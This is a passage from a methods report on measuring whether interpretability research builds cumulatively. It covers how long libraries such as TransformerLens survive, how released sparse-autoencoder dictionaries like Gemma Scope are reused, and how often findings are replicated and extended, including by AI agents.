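| 24 months | 8 | 3 | 5/8 = 0.625 |

Estimated survival at 24 months is 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. By a simple count, 13 of the 20 libraries, or 65%, are still active. The simple count is higher because it treats all eight young libraries as successes, while the estimate in effect counts three of them as inactive by 24 months, as three of the eight older ones were. Leaving out the young libraries doesn't fix the problem, since it gives 5 out of 12, or 42%.

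With so few libraries, the 50% estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about 21% to 79%. The estimate assumes that young libraries have the same prospects as older ones did at the same age. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, found that more recently started projects had a higher risk of going inactive. If that is true of interpretability software, 50% is too high.

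Studies also have to agree on when a library's life ends. Owotogbe and colleagues date it to 180 days after the last commit, while the 2025 study by Malviya Thakur and colleagues uses the last commit itself, so the first method makes the same library's life about half a year longer. Studies must also agree on whether a successor counts as a continuation of the original library. If two of the three invented libraries that stopped at 24 months had been replaced, and the study counted their successors as continuations, survival would be 0.80 × 7/8 = 70%. For cumulativeness, it makes sense to report survival both with and without successors, because the higher figure measures how long a line of work lasts and the lower one measures how long code lasts.

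### How long research software survives

Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of interpretability libraries. The nearest comparison is probably a study by Owotogbe and colleagues of 28 tools for testing how machine-learning models cope with hostile or unusual inputs. In January 2026, five were active, 22 had gone at least 180 days without a commit, and one was archived. The estimated median time to inactivity was 3.39 years, with 92% of tools still active after one year and 30% after five. The paper also gives conflicting estimates of 2.89 years, 86% and 26%.

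CleverHans, a library for testing models by attacking them, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work, but they didn't run the tools to find out. Their search also favoured repositories with many stars, so the tools they missed may have been inactive more often.

Tools for detecting unfair bias in models have a similar record. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) classified 32% of about 60 such tools as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived. They report that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years, but that figure isn't strictly comparable with the robustness figures because they measured lifespans from the first commit to the last, without survival analysis.

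Scientific software in general seems to last longer than robustness tools. Across the 18,247 projects that Malviya Thakur and colleagues studied in 2025, the average was 6.4 active years out of a possible 15. Computer science had the shortest average of any field, at 5.7 years. Code written for a particular publication averaged 3.9 years, and infrastructure averaged 7.4. Part of the contrast with robustness tools comes from the sample, which left out small and barely active repositories. Compared with non-scientific projects of similar size and age, the scientific ones had about an 8% lower risk of going inactive.

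Projects with more core authors and more dependents also tended to last longer. Participation by academics was associated with an 8% higher risk of abandonment, possibly because students and postdocs move on. These are only associations, and software that was going to last anyway may attract more dependents. But they suggest that in interpretability a few shared libraries will survive and many repositories will become inactive soon after the paper comes out. That pattern would be ordinary for research software, so it wouldn't by itself support the replacement hypothesis.

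### TransformerLens and its maintainers

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 and later stopped working on it. Joseph Bloom, the author of SAELens, then maintained TransformerLens, and in March 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. Meyer, a software engineer rather than a researcher, began part time that April. Many changes proposed by outside contributors had gone unanswered for a long time. Within a month, Meyer and the contributors had dealt with all of them, merging about 30 from around 20 people. Counting dependents or downloads wouldn't have revealed this backlog.

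The project then released version 2.0 and adopted semantic versioning, a convention under which only a new major version, such as 3.0, may remove anything users rely on. Earlier releases had sometimes broken users' code without warning, though Meyer couldn't say how often.

The project had to raise small sums a few months at a time, even though more than 500 public repositories relied on the library. In 2025 Meyer appealed on Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of work, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor Meyer was mentoring. Raising $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda had suggested the appeal and paid for two months, and disclosed that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time work had funding until the end of the year.

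Meyer's successor, Jonah Larson, is also a software engineer and had worked with Meyer in a previous job. Larson started contributing in autumn 2025 and became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The announcement gives no reason for Meyer stepping back, so it is unclear whether funding played a part. Larson released version 3.0 on April 17, 2026, finishing a redesign that had taken more than a year.

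Versions 1 and 2 fell behind as new models appeared, and Larson says their biggest problem was the need to reimplement every new architecture. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families. Version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face models in TransformerBridge, which uses an adapter to map their parts onto a common set of names. One adapter serves every model with the same architecture, and the release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson is also working on a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters, which could make the library less dependent on the maintainer's time.

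A study that tracks repositories would record all this as one library with an unbroken history. If Larson had released the bridge under a new name, the same study would have recorded one library as abandoned and another as new. Users have kept the interface they had learned for naming, storing and overwriting activations, while the model implementations underneath are being phased out. This is a fairly strong case of software building on earlier work.

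TransformerLens's handovers to Meyer and Larson both worked, but both came about through personal contacts. Larson's was helped by several months of overlap with Meyer. Projects without that overlap often do badly. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur and colleagues) identified 48 cases where a new contributor took over a dormant project. Only 20.8% of these projects recovered for good, and 58.3% recovered and then declined.

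### How many people a library can lose

The bus factor, or truck factor, is the number of people who would have to leave before a project stalled. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) calculates it as the smallest number of developers who together made half of a project's commits. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) uses the number who made 80%. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes an algorithm that identifies the experts on each file, then keeps removing the developer who is an expert on the most files until more than half of the files have no expert left.

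Suppose four developers made 55, 20, 15 and 10 of a library's 100 commits. The bus factor is 1 by the first definition and 3 by the second. If the most active developer is the only expert on 45 of the library's 100 files, and the next most active is the only expert on another 30, the third definition gives 2. If the most active developer made 30 commits from one email address and 25 from another, and was therefore counted as two people, the first definition would also give 2, making the library look safer than it is.

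Most projects depend on very few people. *Invisible Labor* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 57% of projects had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had a truck factor of 2. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of 36,464 projects, each with at least 10 contributors and 20 stars. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and most of those losses involved just one person. Only 27% of those projects attracted a new core developer, and 96% of the recoveries also involved just one person. The study counts developers as gone after a year without commits, so its figures include people on long breaks and projects that were finished.

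It is therefore normal that TransformerLens relies on one primary maintainer at a time, and it has found a replacement each time, which most projects don't manage. Its bus factor may still be above 1, because many people contribute code. Fewer people may review changes and publish releases, and commit counts measure that work badly. A study of interpretability libraries should calculate the bus factor from the past year's commits, because the full history includes people who have left. It should also count the people who reviewed changes or published a release that year.

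### Moving old experiments to the new interface

Most code written for TransformerLens 2 still runs on version 3.0 through a compatibility layer, which keeps the old interface and activation names. The TransformerLens migration guide sets no hard deadline for code that works this way, but Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer, the old model class, in the next major version and may remove the old activation names too. TransformerLens' later *Model Tables* documentation states that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer. Anyone using Python 3.8 or 3.9 has to stay on version 2, according to the TransformerLens README.

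Some changes are easy to notice. The call that loads a model is different, and four of its options are gone, including the one for spreading a model across several GPUs.

A change to the weights is easier to miss. The old loader adjusted a model's weights by default to simplify certain analyses, but the new one does not. A researcher who updates only the loading call could get different activations with no error message, and might conclude that an old finding had failed to replicate. One extra line of code restores the old processing, but a researcher who hasn't read the guide won't know to add it.

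Developers in other fields often get less help. Modrzejewski and colleagues studied audio libraries and found that release notes named the removed code in 8.9% of removals, or an estimated 4.3% after a hand check for accidental matches. Users were sometimes better informed than these figures suggest, because some notes described the removal in other words and the study didn't count separate migration guides.

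A direct way to measure how much work an upgrade takes is to run the tests of a sample of projects that depend on the library against each new release, and record how many pass unchanged, how many pass after someone follows the guide, and how long the changes take. The sample should include other libraries as well as individual studies. If circuit-tracer, for example, still relies on HookedTransformer when version 4 arrives, its maintainers will have to rewrite it before their own users can upgrade.

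## Tracking the reuse of released dictionaries

Released dictionaries are a good test of whether researchers build on one another's work, because they take a lot of compute to train but are free to use. Unlike software libraries, they also need no upkeep once the weights are uploaded. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports that Google DeepMind used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute on its first set of dictionaries and saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Few academic groups have those resources, but anyone can load the dictionaries with a few lines of code. If teams train their own anyway, either the released ones don't meet their needs or the field is wasting its earlier work.

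Reuse of a released dictionary is fairly easy to find, because researchers have to name the dictionary in their methods section, and usually its layer and size, for the results to make sense. But people will try a free dictionary without relying on it, so a study has to distinguish trial use from dependence.

### The main releases

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024, hoping to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. That October, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presented dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, partly so that other teams wouldn't have to train the same ones again.

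*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger successor for Gemma 3. The technical paper is dated September, but the release came on December 19, so a study of its reuse should start counting from the release date. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

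| Release | Date | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and some layers of 27B) | More than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 256 SAEs covering every layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, all five sizes, base and chat versions | SAEs and transcoders for every layer, plus some networks that span several layers |
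| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 14 groups of SAEs covering every layer |

Neuronpedia makes these releases much easier to use. It hosts interactive demos of both Gemma Scope suites and shows an automatically written label for each feature, along with the words that activate it most. Each feature also has a fixed address, so when Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists feature 50705 in layer 53 of the largest chat model, any reader can look it up. Mistakes in the labels can also spread, since everyone reads the same ones.

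### A ladder of reuse

| Rung | Test |
|---|---|
| Cited | The work names the release but doesn't run it |
| Loaded | Someone runs the weights, but no published conclusion depends on them |
| Used to support a claim | A conclusion would be in doubt if the dictionary were faulty |
| Tested or corrected | The work checks the dictionary or its labels, or fixes a fault |
| Retrained or adapted | Researchers change the weights to suit a new model or purpose |
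| Built into a new release | A later public release reuses the weights, training code or design |

One paper can be on several rungs, so it is best to record them all. A higher rung doesn't always mean the dictionary was more useful. A paper that tests a dictionary and finds it useless is on a higher rung than one that uses a dictionary to make a sound discovery, so the record of each test should also include whether the dictionary passed.

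*Qwen-Scope* cites Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as background, but the Qwen team trained its own dictionaries, so this counts only as a citation. Students' use of Gemma Scope in ARENA course exercises counts as one level above citation.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) both uses and tests the Gemma Scope 2 release. Karne ran 300 sentences in several languages through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active. On average, 39% of the features active for either an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase were active for both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. This result supports a claim about the model, and Karne found a similar pattern in a Llama model using Llama Scope.

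Karne then tested the labels on Neuronpedia. Features with labels about meaning failed to respond to the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as within English. Neuronpedia hosted labels for only four of the model's layers, which also limited what Karne could test.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether features affect a model's output. They studied features that respond to a single word, drawn from 3.9 million on Neuronpedia. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers tested. But with Llama Scope's dictionaries, the word recovered to near its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time, while models compensated less well for the loss of Gemma Scope's features. A finding from one family of dictionaries may therefore not carry over to another, even for the simplest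 features.

#### A flaw in the usual quality score

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a problem with how people judge dictionaries. The usual score is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. In some models, a few enormous activations put most of this variation along a single direction. A dictionary can reproduce that direction almost perfectly, do badly on everything else, and still score well. If the direction accounts for a share *w* of the variation, then

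error on everything else / reported error ≈ 1 / (1 − *w*)

When *w* is 0.99, the error on everything else is about 100 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan measured this ratio in released dictionaries and found a median between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope.

The Qwen-Scope figure is misleadingly high because the test included extreme activations, which the Qwen team had discarded during training. When Delisle and Tan discarded them too, the ratio fell to about 1.03. They had to try three cutoffs because the Qwen team hadn't published its own. Anyone who uses Qwen-Scope without a filter is applying it to extreme activations it wasn't trained on.

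Delisle and Tan also propose a correction that does not change the weights. Researchers can exclude the small group of features that partly point along the dominant direction, then rank the rest by importance. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in a second training run from about 6% to 77.5%.

#### Dictionaries on pruned models

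Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the main components of Gemma 2 2B. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries worked almost as well on the pruned model as new ones trained for it. Gupte and colleagues then pruned the dictionaries by 25%, with similar results. Their paper is on the "adapted" rung because they changed the dictionaries.

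The comparison is less controlled than it looks because the training data differed. The researchers trained the new dictionaries on the Pile, a public text collection, believing that Gemma Scope had used it, but Lieberum and colleagues had trained Gemma Scope on text similar to Gemma 1's training data.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested official dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. After they pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with the Wanda method, the dictionary failed to reproduce 2.4% of the variation, up from 1.1% before pruning. They conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, up to moderate levels of pruning.

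Their own figures give reason to doubt this, because the pruned model's perplexity (higher means worse text prediction) rose from 64 to about 34,000. The dictionary still reproduced the model's activations, but the model could barely predict text, so this is poor evidence that the dictionary's features kept their meaning. The same pruning damaged Gemma 2 2B less, but there the unexplained share rose from 26.7% to 37.3%.

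### How to find the uses

1. List every name a release goes by. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, writes "GemmaScope 2" without the first space. The list should also include the names that appear in code. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face shows how to load a dictionary through SAELens with the release name `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`. Few scripts would contain that string by accident. However, a template on the same page mentions a GPT-2 release in a comment, so a code search should ignore comments, or it will find GPT-2 users who only copied the template.

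2. Search the papers and any public code they link to. The search should include Neuronpedia addresses, because someone who only looks up features there never runs a loading call.

3. Work out which release each paper used. Cho and colleagues cite the 2024 Gemma Scope paper for their Gemma 3 dictionaries as well as their Gemma 2 ones, so a citation count would credit the wrong suite. The name of the model is a better guide. Documentation can be wrong too. Google's page for the 4B chat dictionaries describes one folder as belonging to the 270M base model.

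4. Check a sample by hand, including papers without a loading call. Suppose 300 papers name a release and 100 of them come with code that loads it (these numbers are invented). A hand check of 50 of the 100 finds that 45 really used the dictionary. A check of 50 of the other 200 finds 10 more users. The estimate is then 90 + 40 = 130 users, and counting only loading calls would have given 100.

5. Count papers, code repositories and claims separately. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026), a study of 191,375 model repositories on Hugging Face, does this because one paper may describe several artifacts and one repository may contain several packages. Each use should also have a note of whether its authors helped make the dictionary.

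Download counts can't replace this work. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* landing page, which contains no weights. Those are in separate repositories for the different models. A study that relied on the landing page would find no use of what Google DeepMind believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. *ArtifactLinker* (2026) maps models, datasets, papers and code using items with more than 1,000 downloads a month, a threshold that would also exclude the landing page.

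Adding up the downloads of the separate repositories would be better, but automated downloads would still inflate the total, as they do for libraries. The total would also leave out people who study features on Neuronpedia without downloading anything.

### When the model goes out of date

Researchers use a dictionary less once they abandon the model it was trained on, though pruned and fine-tuned versions of that model can keep the dictionary in use a little longer. Google's *Gemma Scope* page still offers the original suite to people who work with Gemma 2, so any fall in the suite's use is due to researchers' choices rather than its removal.

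One useful measure is handover time, or how long a new release takes to overtake the old one in research papers. If the old suite appeared in 30, 28, 20 and 12 papers in the four quarters after its successor came out, and the new suite appeared in 2, 10, 22 and 30, the handover would happen in the third quarter. These counts have to exclude coursework. Google DeepMind says the ARENA material will switch to Gemma Scope 2, which will move many students to the new suite without their choosing it.

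A quick handover could mean that researchers are carrying their knowledge forward or starting again, so a study also needs a recheck rate. This is the share of findings from the old dictionaries that someone has tested with the new ones, counting only findings that later papers still rely on. If researchers have rechecked 10 of 40 such findings and 7 held up (again, invented numbers), the recheck rate is 25%. The other 30 are untested, so nobody knows whether they apply to the new model.

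Rechecking matters because successive dictionary suites can behave differently. The hidden error that Delisle and Tan measured was negligible in Gemma Scope but not in Gemma Scope 2. Borobia and colleagues' results are also hard to compare across generations because, even before pruning, the Gemma 2 dictionary left about 24 times as much variation unexplained as the Gemma 3 one and used far more features at a time.

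Nobody appears to have published a handover time or a recheck rate for any of these releases. Gemma Scope 2 is a year old, so there should be enough papers to try measuring both.

### Google DeepMind's second suite

Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2 after it had cut back its research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the cutback in 2025. They had tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the detector hadn't seen. Linear probes were nearly perfect. Detectors based on about 20 SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests, and fine-tuning the Gemma Scope dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

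Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but they expected the technique to remain useful for investigating strange model behaviour. SAEs had helped them spot formatting quirks in their own test data.

McDougall and colleagues take the same position in the paper on the second suite. They are "less excited" about inventing new SAE designs, but encouraged by what other people did with the first release. They trained a trillion parameters' worth of SAEs for the second, which is better evidence that they still have some interest in SAEs than the statement alone.

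The second suite also incorporates lessons from the first. Google DeepMind says that a technique called Matryoshka training fixes certain flaws found in Gemma Scope. The technique reduces absorption, a known flaw of SAEs in which a feature for a general concept, such as Asia, fails to activate because a more specific one, such as India, activates instead. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned dictionaries from the base models, as Smith and colleagues had recommended. In addition to reusing the type of SAE, they adapted the original training code and tutorial.

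This is still one team building on its own work. The team itself claims that outsiders made good use of the first suite, and a company can have other reasons for a release, such as publicity for its models.

*Qwen-Scope* is stronger evidence, because it came from another company more than a year after Smith and colleagues' tests had reduced enthusiasm. The Qwen team used an existing design that keeps only the strongest features, and borrowed a method from Gao and colleagues to stop features from becoming permanently inactive. It then used the dictionaries in its own model development, for example to reduce unwanted switches from English into Chinese. The design of dictionaries is therefore spreading between companies, even though one of its main developers has stopped trying to improve it. But only the counts described above can show whether outside researchers depend on the weights.

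### What studies of model lineage offer

Researchers have traced how language models descend from one another, and their methods would suit dictionaries. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers can tag a model with the one they built it from, and the study used these tags to draw family trees. One IBM model has 146 descendants across five generations. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Plotting the growth in adapted versions of a dictionary in the same way would show when interest in it had peaked.

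*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found these tags on only 29.6% of 1.92 million models. The tags also record only direct descent between models, so Gemma Scope 2 would look unrelated to Gemma Scope.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traces dependencies backward from four language models. An AI agent read the official papers, model pages and code, listed everything each model depended on, and repeated the search for each item it found. This recovered 2,526 artifacts and 9,112 links. Of those links, 1,654 belong to chains that lead back from the four models and passed a check by a second AI model. Only 28 of the 1,654 involved one model's weights being derived from another's. Far more involved training data, including data that other models had written or filtered, which a map of weights alone would have missed.

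Several of their rules would carry over. They separate dependencies that affect training from those that only influence decisions, and leave out general citations and comparisons with rival models. When a source names only a model family, they record the family and wait for better evidence before choosing a version. The same rule would handle papers that say "Gemma Scope" without specifying which dictionary they used. They also attach the supporting passage to each link so a person can check it. The links they find are a minimum, because nobody can trace a dependency that developers didn't document.

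Working backwards would also show what share of SAE studies use a released dictionary at all, which counting a release's users can't. A researcher could take a random sample of recent papers and record whether each team loaded a dictionary or trained its own, and why. Borobia and colleagues trained 80 dictionaries, and Delisle and Tan trained several for each of their models, because both teams needed copies that differed only in their random starting point. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few such copies. If fewer teams train their own after releases like this one, the released dictionaries are saving researchers work as intended.

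## Measuring how often findings are replicated and then extended

Researchers can build on a published circuit or feature for years without anyone checking whether the original claim was right. Research is cumulative only if earlier results hold up, and replication is the most direct way to find out whether they do. But researchers use "replication" for several different tests, so the same set of results can have a very high or very low replication rate depending on the test used.

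### What counts as a replication

| Test | What changes | What success shows | What failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Only the computer | The code produces the published numbers | Missing files, software that no longer runs, or a mistake in the paper |
| Repeating the method | The code, and often the data | The result doesn't depend on one team's implementation | A mistake by either team, or a description too vague to follow |
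| Testing the claim on a new model | The model | The claim applies more widely | The claim is narrower than it seemed, or the method doesn't suit the new model |

A study should record replications of a method separately from replications of a finding, because they support different conclusions. When Goodfire repeated Anthropic's circuit tracing, it chose a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. This tests whether the method works, but it doesn't check what Anthropic found in its own models.

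A failed replication on a new model is especially easy to misread. Lindsey reported in 2026 that some Claude models showed signs of introspection, the ability to report on their own internal states. The data fitted three explanations: large models generally gain this ability from training after pretraining, Anthropic's particular training produces it, or only the most advanced Claude models have it. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, tested the first explanation on a large model from Meta and got a negative result. This is evidence against the general claim, but the finding about Claude could still be correct.

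Outsiders can often test findings about models like Claude only by trying to reproduce them on a different model. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so nobody outside the company can rerun the code or repeat the method on the same model.

Some replications change several things at once. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* retested a technique for finding which features change when a model undergoes further training. It used a different model with only 33 million parameters, different data, and crosscoders instead of SAEs. The key results held, and success under so many changes is good evidence that a technique is robust. If the replication had failed, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

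Researchers testing a claim on a new model also have to decide what counts as the same finding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways a component of one model can correspond to a component of another. The two components may have the same function, be in similar positions, appear at similar points in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

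The paper tested two of these on attention heads that look at the previous token (a word or piece of a word), using four sizes of the Pythia language model and nine training runs of each size that differed only in random seed. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, whatever the seed or size, but their positions in the model varied more. A replication that looked for such a head in one particular layer could therefore fail where a search of the whole model would succeed. The paper measured only where the heads looked, which doesn't establish what they do for the model.

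### Attempted, succeeded, extended

Three rates describe what happens to a set of papers:

- The attempt rate is the share of papers that someone has tried to replicate.
- The success rate is the share of those attempts that succeeded.
- The extension rate is the share of successfully replicated papers that someone then extended.

Suppose a study follows 100 interpretability papers. (The numbers are invented.)

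| Stage | Papers | Share of the previous stage | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 100 | | 100% |
| Attempted | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 60% | 12% |
| Extended | 6 | 50% | 6% |

Researchers replicated and then extended 6% of the papers (0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06), but they extended 50% of the findings that replicated. A critic could cite the 6% and a defender the 50%, and both would be right. The 6% is low mainly because nobody tested 80 of the 100 papers, and the 50% leaves those papers out. A study should therefore report the share of papers tested, the share of those that replicated, and the share of replicated findings that were extended, along with the counts.

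Neither figure measures how many of the 100 findings are true. The number that would replicate could be anywhere from 12, if every untested finding failed, to 92, if every one succeeded. The 60% success rate applies to the whole sample only if the tested papers were typical, and they probably weren't, because people prefer to test famous claims or ones they already doubt. Even if the papers had been chosen at random, 12 successes in 20 attempts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

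Unpublished failures inflate the measured success rate. If ten more teams had each tried a different paper, failed and published nothing, the real success rate would be 12 out of 30 (40%) rather than 12 out of 20 (60%). Searching forum posts and the issue pages of code repositories will recover some of these attempts, but not the ones people abandoned without posting about them.

Researchers can also extend papers that no one has replicated. Suppose they extended 29 of the 80 untested papers and one of the eight that failed replication. That brings the total to 36 extended papers, of which only six, or 17%, were successfully replicated first. A citation study would count all 36 as building on earlier work.

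Some of the other 30 may include an unlabelled test of the original result. A team that improves an SAE training method usually runs the original method for comparison, and would probably notice if it didn't work. But a team that edits certain layers because an earlier paper located facts there may never check that finding. So it is worth recording whether each extension reproduced the original result.

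A test of a finding on a new model could count as either a replication or an extension, so a study needs a rule to avoid counting it twice. A sensible rule is to count the test as an extension if the team running it first reproduced the finding on the original model, and as a replication attempt otherwise. The study should also give others the same amount of time, perhaps three years, to test and extend each paper.

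### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected some of the data needed to calculate these rates. They coded 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals by whether anyone had replicated them. They gave a claim 0 if it had been replicated, 0.5 if it had been partly replicated and 1 if replication had failed, and used a separate code if they found no attempt. They looked for evidence in published replications, later papers, GitHub issues, forum posts and authors' corrections.

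The paper doesn't report how many claims fell into each category. The analysis script has code for replication tables, but that code is switched off. Even the totals wouldn't give a rate for the whole field, because Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main types of method rather than sampling them at random.

The labels would also need checking. One evaluation of SAEs counts as replicated because its results are "consistent with independent SAE evaluations". Agreement with similar studies is useful evidence, but weaker than repeating the experiment. If many labels rest on such agreement, the success rate would be too high.

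The results they do report concern wording. They ranked evidence on three levels: observing a correlation, intervening on the model, and showing either what would have happened in a particular case or that a mechanism is the only one. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. A typical example is patching a set of components and then calling them "the circuit", which can imply that no other circuit exists.

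This matters for replication because a vague claim can pass an easy test. Another team may confirm that patching those components changes the output, which supports the modest reading of the claim but not the stronger one, that the model has no other way to do the task. Researchers replicating a finding should state which version they are testing. Joshi and colleagues stress that strong wording doesn't make a finding unreliable, and mention a paper with such wording whose findings several groups had replicated.

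Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding, with some human checks. Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models recode the claims and measured their agreement, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 for the level of evidence a method provides, 0.56 for the level the wording suggests, and 0.11 for the coder's confidence. The share of claims coded as too strongly worded ranged from 34% to 66% across models. They did not report agreement on replication status, so the reliability of the replication labels is unknown.

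### One replication and its extension

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) studies what a language model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. One prompt states that the iPhone was developed by Google and then repeats the sentence without its last word. The model can complete the sentence with "Apple", the answer it learned, or copy "Google" from the prompt.

Ortu and colleagues reported that attention heads influenced the outcome more than the model's other main components did. A few specialised heads largely decided the outcome by promoting or suppressing the copied answer. They found this in both GPT-2 small and the much larger Pythia 6.9B.

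Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, and first had to repair the code and dataset. The code was spread over several versions of the repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes. The dataset was supposed to contain only facts that the model completed correctly when nothing contradicted them, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 of the 10,000 for Pythia met this condition.

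After they rebuilt the dataset, the main findings held on both models. But the Pythia results, both new and original, did not support one detail, Ortu and colleagues' claim that the model holds factual information at the position of the subject ("iPhone" in the example).

Dotsinski and colleagues then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Pythia 6.9B and only slightly larger. Recall and copying still competed, but the specialised heads were much harder to find. In GPT-2 small, strengthening two heads' attention to the false answer raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Doing the same to the closest equivalent heads in Llama raised it only from 15% to 22%.

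This could be because Llama spreads the work over more heads, or because the technique for finding the heads works badly on it. The technique reads off a model's predictions at its middle layers, and earlier research had suggested that it is unreliable for larger models. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, so their result is only weak evidence that the finding itself fails on Llama.

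They also found limits within GPT-2 small. When they turned the repeated sentence into a question, about half the answers were factual without adjusting any heads. Adjusting the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject areas, including cars and computers. The prompts in those areas often contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007".

Counted by paper, this is one attempt, one success and one extension, but the extension mostly added limits to the original claim. A study should therefore count individual claims as well as papers and record whether each extension widened or narrowed the claim. This work took only 57 hours of computing for the final results and another 40.5 for tests and failed runs, so computing time alone doesn't explain why a finding of this size would go untested.

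### Replication by AI agents

AI agents could raise the attempt rate considerably. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), people took 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one piece of interpretability research, and an automated system called MechEvalAgent was faster. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the same results, and whether the finding carries over to new models or data.

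Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 pieces of research. Ten were AI agents' attempts to replicate published papers, ten were agents' answers to open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories written by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check.

That figure shouldn't be read as a failure rate for published interpretability research, because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 items. The rule was also strict, since a failure in any one of an item's three evaluations counted. Many failures came from missing packages or mismatched data shapes. In another case, the replication found an overlapping circuit but scored it at 0.72 instead of 0.66, because the original had used only some of the examples. This is a fault in the original, but the main finding may well be sound.

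MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human evaluators identified, plus 51 that they missed. When it did not run the code, its agreement with the human evaluators fell from over 80% to about 45%. However, only one person evaluated each item, and all three evaluators were authors of the paper.

*Mechanist* describes a harder test. Its agents received the main claim of each of 16 recent papers, but neither the paper nor its code, and had to design their own experiments. Human experts gave the system 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores measure the quality of the experiments, not the share of claims that replicated. An agent could score well after getting a different result from the original, as long as it gave a plausible reason for the difference.

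Bai and colleagues warn that an agent asked to replicate a known paper may rely on conclusions it has memorised. Withholding the paper doesn't prevent this if it was in the agent's training data, so the best test cases are papers published after the agent's training ended.

Volunteers have also started using agents to replicate papers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia would list replications made with MechInterp-Replication, a tool by Zach Goldfine. Users ask a coding agent to replicate a named paper on a chosen model, then submit the results to a shared repository.

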